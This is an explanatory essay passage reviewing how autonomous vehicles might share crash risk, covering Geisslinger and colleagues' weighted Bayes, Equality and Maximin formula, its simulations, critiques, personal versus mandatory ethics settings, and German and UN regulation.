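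Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma, in which people approve of self-sacrificing vehicles but do not want to buy one, may be milder when the sacrifice is only a small risk. That is plausible, since many people would enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a good chance of surviving. But participants only said where the vehicle should drive, whereas the earlier surveys found selfishness mainly in answers about which vehicle people would buy. The participants also had nothing to lose, and Krügel and Uhl want to see the result replicated in an experiment where participants lose money if "their" vehicle crashes.

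### Five requirements and the evidence on acceptance

Before proposing a formula, Geisslinger and colleagues compare four approaches against their five requirements. They judge the algorithms derived from each theory rather than the theory as a whole.

| Approach | Representation of reality | Technical feasibility | Universality | Social acceptance | Explainability and transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
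| Deontology, as a set of rules | Limited, since rules ignore probabilities | Easy to code, but rules can conflict | Poor, since every unusual case needs a rule | Possibly lower, since duties depend on context | Good |
| Utilitarianism | Better, since it can include many factors | Suits software that optimises, but benefits are hard to calculate | Good | Possibly higher, since laypeople lean towards it | Weaker than with fixed rules |
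| Virtue ethics, learned from examples | Adequate | Shown by software that imitates drivers | Doubtful in rare situations | Possibly higher if a vehicle fits its role, such as an ambulance | The most serious problem |
| Ethics of risk | Best, since it includes probabilities | Plausible, but new to trajectory planning | Good | Possibly higher, since people asked for studies with uncertainty | Good |

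Ethics of risk, the part of ethics that asks which risks may be imposed on whom, comes out best in the comparison. For engineering, this is fairly convincing, because every decision a vehicle makes involves uncertainty, and a method that works with probabilities suits ordinary driving as well as crashes. It is less clear whether ethics of risk is a real alternative to utilitarianism. One of its principles, the Bayes principle, requires the vehicle to choose the option with the lowest total risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is utilitarian.

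The evidence on social acceptance is much weaker. Geisslinger and colleagues define acceptance as society's inclination towards a particular theory, but few people have an inclination towards ethics of risk as such. People accept or reject a vehicle that behaves in a certain way, and someone who likes the theory might still refuse to ride in a vehicle that follows it.

For utilitarianism, Geisslinger and colleagues cite the approval of utilitarian vehicles in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, but the same participants were reluctant to ride in one, which is a problem for acceptance in practice. For ethics of risk, their only evidence is Frison, Wintersberger and Riener's *First Person Trolley Problem* (2016), a six-page conference paper on a driving simulator. Geisslinger and colleagues report that its respondents wanted future studies to include uncertainties and risks, but a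 wish for more realistic studies does not show that anyone would accept a vehicle that follows ethics of risk. Krügel and Uhl's later survey is better evidence, though it shows only that people are willing to trade off risks, not that they would accept this particular formula.

### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a person as

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm it would do. Both depend on the vehicle's trajectory. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* uses the same definition.

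The collision probability reflects uncertainty about the vehicle's surroundings. The sensors are noisy and have a limited range, the software may misclassify an object or get its position wrong, and other people's movements can't be predicted with certainty. The probability also has to account for people hidden from the sensors, so a trajectory close to a row of parked cars gets a slightly higher value, which may be a reason to slow down. Assessing risk this way has an advantage over the trolley problem in the case of the child who steps out from behind the parked cars, because the vehicle can respond to the danger before there is a dilemma.

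Geisslinger and colleagues rate harm from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for a death in their examples. They want to estimate it mainly from kinetic energy, using the vehicles' masses, the difference in speed, the angle of impact and the type of road user. They reject putting a price on lives. They also reject counting the years of healthy life that someone would lose, because this would favor the young and the German commission forbids using age. They think there is no need yet to compare a death with a lifelong disability, since no vehicle can predict which will happen. This seems too quick, because any scale for harm makes such comparisons, and Keeling's point about settled values applies to it. Geisslinger and colleagues' vehicle also has no information about how many people are in another car, which Krügel and Uhl's participants took into account. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected vehicles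 could share this information.

### Three principles and why each fails alone

Once the vehicle has estimated everyone's risk on a trajectory, it needs a way to compare trajectories. Geisslinger and colleagues use three principles. Each gives a cost, and the vehicle should choose the trajectory where the cost is lowest:

- **Bayes:** JB = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, the total risk to everyone.
- **Equality:** JE = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people, which is how far their risks differ.
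- **Maximin:** JM = the largest of H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer.

The Bayes principle is problematic because it does not account for who bears the risk. A vehicle could put a large risk on one cyclist if this reduced the combined risk to many other people by slightly more.

The Equality principle can lead to absurd results. Suppose that on one trajectory two people will certainly die, while on another, one person has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 0.01 and the other is perfectly safe. The difference in risk is 0 on the first trajectory, where both risks are 1, and 0.0001 on the second, where the risks are 0.0001 and 0. A vehicle programmed only to minimize this difference would therefore choose the first trajectory and kill both people.

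The Maximin principle goes wrong because it ignores probability. Suppose one trajectory carries a 1% chance of a harm of 1 to one person, while everyone else is safe. On the other trajectory, that person and a group of others will each certainly suffer a harm of 0.99. Maximin compares only the greatest possible harm on each trajectory, so the vehicle would choose the second and injure everybody very severely, however large the group. Geisslinger and colleagues take this problem from Keeling, who had criticized an earlier algorithm based on Maximin.

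They therefore add the three costs together:

J = wB × JB + wE × JE + wM × JM

The weights wB, wE and wM set how much each principle counts. Poszler and her colleagues compare this combination of principles to proposals for allocating donor organs, where no single principle seems adequate either. They also multiply the sum by a factor that discounts risks further in the future, because a vehicle can usually still avoid a danger five seconds away but may not be able to avoid one half a second away.

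The weighted sum avoids both absurd choices as long as the weights are not extreme. Geisslinger and colleagues do not calculate this, but with all three weights set to 1, the sum (lower is better) is 3 for the two certain deaths and about 0.01 for the tiny risk. In the Maximin example with a group of ten, it is 11.88 for injuring everybody and 1.11 for the 1% risk to one person. Only the Bayes principle favors the 1% risk in this example, since the Maximin and Equality principles both favor injuring everybody.

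Maximin is useful, however, because it treats a possible death as worse than a small harm that is sure to happen, even when the risk is the same. The Bayes and Equality principles rate a 1% chance of death and a harm of 0.01 that is sure to happen equally, because both are a risk of 0.01.

### Back to the trolley problem

Geisslinger and colleagues then apply the formula to the trolley problem, which they expect people to keep asking about. The vehicle must hit either one person or five, every collision is certain, and a death counts as a harm of 1. They also consider a variant in which the one person would still die if hit, but the five would survive with a harm of 0.2 each.

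| Principle | Kill one | Kill five | Injure five (0.2 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Equality | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the original case, only the Bayes principle favors killing one person. The other two produce a tie, so software that followed either of them alone would have to choose at random. Any Bayes weight above zero breaks the tie, and the vehicle then kills one person, the choice most people would make.

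The Equality principle produces a tie only if the calculation leaves out the vehicle's passenger, who is unharmed either way. The following calculation is not in the paper. With a passenger whose risk is 0, there are seven people instead of six. If the vehicle kills one, that person's risk differs from those of six others, so the cost is 6. If it kills five, each of their risks differs from those of two safe people, so the cost is 10, and the Equality principle now also favors killing one. Geisslinger and colleagues say the calculation should include the risk to the vehicle itself, so 6 and 10 seem to be the right numbers for a vehicle with someone inside. Adding a safe bystander would change the costs to 7 and 15. In real traffic, the result could therefore depend on whom the software counts as part of the situation.

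In the variant with injuries, the Bayes principle gives a tie, because five harms of 0.2 add up to one death. Equality and Maximin both favor hitting the five, so the vehicle does so if either has any weight. Many people would probably agree that five moderate injuries are better than a death. But the tie depends on valuing each injury at 0.2. At 0.3 each, the total risk of hitting the five is 1.5, so the Bayes principle favors killing the one person. The other two principles still favor hitting the five. With the Equality and Maximin weights at 1, the vehicle would kill the one person only if the Bayes weight were above 8.4.

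## A working algorithm and who should set its values

In 2021 the formula for sharing risk existed only on paper. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built it into software that can drive a simulated car, and they made the code public. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The new version of the formula adds a limit on risk and discounts the risk of people who caused the danger. It leaves open what the weights should be.

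### How the software picks a trajectory

The software goes through four steps and then starts again, many times during a drive:

1. It samples possible trajectories and calculates each road user's risk on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. The vehicle carries out the cheapest of these.

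For the first step, a neural network predicts where the other road users will probably go, and the software uses those predictions to calculate the probability of a collision. The harm estimate, which is based on American crash records, is the probability that a collision causes a serious injury or worse, given the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact. Mass has a large effect on this estimate. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 15,000 kg truck at 50 km/h, the formula gives a change in speed of about 45 km/h for the car and 5 km/h for the truck. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate formula because they have no vehicle around them for protection.

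The harm estimate treats every serious injury and every death alike, which is the kind of comparison that Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The second step uses the maximum acceptable risk, a limit that a trajectory may exceed only if no other trajectory is available. In Geisslinger and colleagues' example, a car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit. The limit cannot be zero, because a vehicle allowed no risk would never move. Speed limits already trade safety against traffic flow in a similar way, but without stating a level of risk. The researchers suggest starting with the current safety level of human drivers, though they think autonomous vehicles will have to be much safer before most people accept them.

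The limit also determines when comfort and travel time count, because the cost in the third step includes them alongside risk only if there is a valid trajectory. A higher limit therefore permits more dangerous maneuvers and lets the vehicle trade safety for speed in more situations. How much risk to accept to save a minute of travel is also an ethical question, and the paper discusses it less than the weights.

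### A discount for people who cause the danger

The new risk cost subtracts a term for responsibility, which the 2021 formula left out:

J = wB × JB + wE × JE + wM × JM − wB × JR

The first three terms are the Bayes, Equality and Maximin principles with their weights. For JR, the software multiplies each person's risk by a number r, which is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always stays below 1, and adds up the results. (The preprint prints JB instead of JR in the last term, but the text makes clear that JR is meant.)

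Suppose a pedestrian runs across the road against a red light. The car can stay on course, with a risk of 0.3 to him, or swerve, with a risk of 0.2 to a cyclist who did nothing wrong (the numbers are made up). The Bayes principle alone favors swerving. If the pedestrian's r is 0.5, his risk counts as only 0.15, and the car stays on course. The discount does not apply to the Equality and Maximin terms, so he keeps some protection whatever he did.

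Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r. The software detects a violation by checking whether the collision would happen outside the area that the person could legally reach. Motor vehicles always get a small r, which depends on their mass. A driver who could have avoided a collision, such as one who runs into the car in front, is also more responsible for it. The discount is meant to be fair, and they also hope it will discourage people from stepping in front of autonomous vehicles, knowing that the vehicles will stop.

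The mathematics seems to contain a slip. The new version divides JB by the number of road users to keep costs on the same scale in busy and empty streets, but the preprint does not divide JR. With four people on the road, the risk to a man whose r is 0.5 would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so this part of the cost would fall as his risk rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so JR presumably needs the same division.

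A harder problem is that software cannot determine why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who contrasts a careless pedestrian with one who is running for his life. They accept that the vehicle will not be able to distinguish the two. The child who steps out from behind parked cars is a more common case. Her risk would presumably count for less because she broke a rule, and the software would make no allowance for her age, which few of the subjects in the Osnabrück experiment would have accepted.

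### The simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the software in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared three planners: the ethical one with equal weights, a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest for each group of people. Both planners that took risk into account lowered it for everybody. The ethical planner clearly reduced the risks to other road users compared with the selfish one, especially for vulnerable road users, while raising the car's own risk only slightly. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the highest risks because a collision hurts them most.

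The accidents provide less clear evidence. Harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. That may be right, but it means the main result is about risks the software estimated, and a planner that minimizes an estimate will usually score well on that estimate.

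Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The standard planner is also easy to outperform, and no manufacturer uses either of the alternatives. According to Presseportal, the Munich researchers planned to try the software on the road in their research vehicle EDGAR.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only as an example. Another simulation shows that equal weights are not neutral. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, scored four ways of dealing with a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. They gave equal weight to a policymaker who cares about the law, a driver who wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist. Overtaking with very little clearance scored best, and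 staying behind the cyclist scored worst.

### Whose estimate of the risk

The software calculates everybody's risk from the vehicle's own information. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, think this is a mistake. An autonomous vehicle might, for example, overtake a slower car through that car's blind spot and cut in front of it. The vehicle has tracked the other car the whole time and rates the maneuver as safe, but the other driver did not see it coming and may be frightened or move into its path.

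They simulated 683 scenarios with a vehicle that minimized either the risk from its own perspective, the risk from the others' perspective, or the average of the two. Compared with minimizing only the vehicle's own risk, minimizing the average lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimizing only the others' risk did worst overall because it put the vehicle in much more danger. The vehicle could also drive more assertively when the others could easily predict what it would do.

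Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich software ignores differences in both uncertainty and harm between road users. They are right about uncertainty but seem to be wrong about harm, since the Munich formula gives the car and the truck very different values. Their results depend on uncertainty levels that they set by hand, because there are hardly any good models yet of how other people predict an autonomous vehicle. Their point still matters for social acceptance, because people may refuse to accept a vehicle that keeps startling them, even if it never hits anyone.

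### One setting for everybody or a personal one

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to come from "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users". In the same passage, they say that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different values. They also call user choice an important requirement, which is hard to combine with a consensus among all road users.

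In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory ethics setting. They started from the prisoner's dilemma that also worried Bergmann and colleagues, and concluded that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest, even if it might sacrifice them in a rare dilemma.

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed the opposite in the same year. Their "ethical knob" would let passengers choose any setting from altruistic, which puts other people first, through impartial to egoistic. The passenger would bear the burden of the decision, and the manufacturer would only have to ensure that the car carries it out. This respects people's different moral views. It might also increase acceptance, since participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys were reluctant to buy cars whose moral settings the state had fixed.

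The problem with the knob is that its setting affects people who have no say in it, such as a cyclist whom the car overtakes. Geisslinger and colleagues seem to recognize this when they say that the limit on risk concerns all road users, not just the people in the vehicle. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge later mentioned a standardized, mandatory framework as a possible goal, citing Gogoll and Müller.

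Society could try to have both by fixing a range and letting users choose within it. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe a framework set from above that leaves room for changes from below. But the prisoner's dilemma would return inside the range, because most people would have a reason to choose its selfish end. A better compromise might be a knob that turns only one way. Everybody would start from the common setting, and users could take on more risk for the sake of others but could not shift more onto them. They could also choose a slower or smoother ride, as long as this put nobody else at greater risk. Users would have much less choice than Contissa and his colleagues had in mind.

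National settings avoid the worst of this problem, since people in one country share the same roads. But they create a practical difficulty, because a car would have to change its ethical settings when it crossed a border.

### The complaint about mixed principles

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published both the algorithm and a criticism of it in 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the algorithm takes some principles out of context and that these principles can oppose each other in certain scenarios. Suryana and colleagues describe the complaint as one about a lack of transparency in how the designers chose the principles, how the algorithm resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit with the law and social expectations.

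The complaint seems justified for the Maximin principle. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the principle to Rawls, who was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, not single maneuvers in traffic. Because Maximin ignores how unlikely a harm is, they modify it by raising the greatest possible harm to a power of 1 or more. If the power is 5, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.03, but a harm of 1 stays at 1. The change therefore gives less weight to moderate injuries but not to the gravest harms, however improbable, and it still does not take probability into account.

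The objection that the principles conflict is weaker, because the weighted sum is meant to resolve those conflicts. The main problem is that nobody has justified any particular weights.

Poszler and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in their 2023 review, *Applying Ethical Theories to the Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Citing Kirchmair and Paulo, they write that theories may depart from their original form when combined, and that a new reading of a strict principle such as Maximin must be made transparent. The review covers 101 publications. They find advantages and disadvantages in every theory and conclude that only combinations can offset the drawbacks. All 19 publications with a concrete technical proposal combined at least two theories. They admit, however, that further research is needed to establish whether the theories' faults cancel out. A mixture could still favor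 majorities, as utilitarianism does, and give too much weight to very unlikely deaths, as Maximin does.

### The 2024 model and its unfinished list

Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge were more open about such changes in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), which sets out five steps for dangerous situations. The vehicle first calculates the risks of each trajectory. It then checks whether it can keep certain duties, such as not exposing anyone to more than a set risk. If it cannot, it disregards comfort and travel time. Next, it excludes trajectories that combine a high probability of collision with severe harm to the same person. It multiplies each remaining risk by a factor for the type of road user, for example 1 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles. Finally, it chooses the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of total risk and inequality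 of risk.

In this model, maximin is a ban in the third step instead of a weighted term. The ban applies only when a severe harm is also likely, which corrects maximin's neglect of probability much better than the exponent did. The factors in the fourth step replace most of the responsibility term. A risk of 0.5 to a car passenger now counts for less than a risk of 0.3 to a pedestrian. Pedestrians' estimated harm is already higher, so they benefit twice, which Poszler and her colleagues intend.

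They illustrate the model with a vehicle that can hit an oncoming car, the car in front, a pedestrian on the sidewalk or a wall. The vehicle hits the oncoming car. With their numbers, this option has both the lowest total risk and the lowest inequality even before the vehicle excludes any trajectory or applies any factors, so the vehicle would choose it with any weights. The example therefore shows how the calculation works, but it doesn't show how much the choice of values can affect the result.

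All the numbers are placeholders. According to the paper, somebody still has to specify the duties, the thresholds for probability and harm, the types of road users and their factors, and the principles for distributing risk with their weights. Poszler and her colleagues suggest having experts deliberate about these and using surveys to find out what the public prefers. They do not want to adopt survey results blindly, and they rule out any preference that the law forbids. This makes the job clearer than the call for a social consensus did, but it also shows how large it is. In most surveys, people choose whom a car should save, which does not establish whether a cyclist's factor should be 0.8 or 0.6.

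### Why the public should decide, and what it can decide

In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that regulation should draw on both moral philosophy and public opinion, because neither alone determines what is moral. They borrow a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, under which a policy has more support the better it fits public preferences and established moral theories. Where the result is unclear, they use human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, the public is divided over whether vehicles should consider age, and Kantians and utilitarians disagree too, but human rights law forbids discrimination, so they conclude that vehicles should ignore age.

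Hölzer (2025) mostly agrees with the book in the review *Enter Technico* but finds its method incomplete. Paulo and Kirchmair seem to add up theory and public opinion, whereas in Rawls's reflective equilibrium each corrects the other. Human rights can exclude some policies but may still permit several. This is a serious limit here because a great many sets of weights would violate nobody's rights.

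Hölzer also thinks the book may have reversed a central figure. Paulo and Kirchmair, like Paulo and colleagues, report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to save more lives. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data suggest that 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If so, the preference for saving the larger group is much less secure than the forced choices in Osnabrück and on the Moral Machine website make it look, and is less useful as common ground between the public and the theorists.

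Hölzer's main complaint is that no engineer contributed to the book. Current vehicles cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair leave probabilities aside when they defend trolley cases, but then demand that regulation consider them. Hölzer concludes that vehicles should brake by default in a crash, because swerving adds risks they cannot foresee. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the review as a doctoral student in Hamburg.

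This overlaps with Davnall's argument, but Hölzer can also point to regulation. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a vehicle may swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with another road user, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. These rules forbid swerving into the adult on the sidewalk to spare the child, which the Munich software could do if its estimates favored it. If those estimates were perfect, a fixed preference for braking would sometimes lead to avoidable deaths, so the disagreement is largely about how far to trust them. For now, it seems reasonable to be cautious about relying on them in emergencies.

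Germany has settled a few of these matters by law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, above property for example. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Hölzer still described these requirements as the law in December 2025. Part of the ethics setting is therefore already mandatory in Germany, and no manufacturer could sell a car there with an option to favor the young. But the three requirements contain no weights and no maximum acceptable risk, so a manufacturer who meets them still has to choose both.
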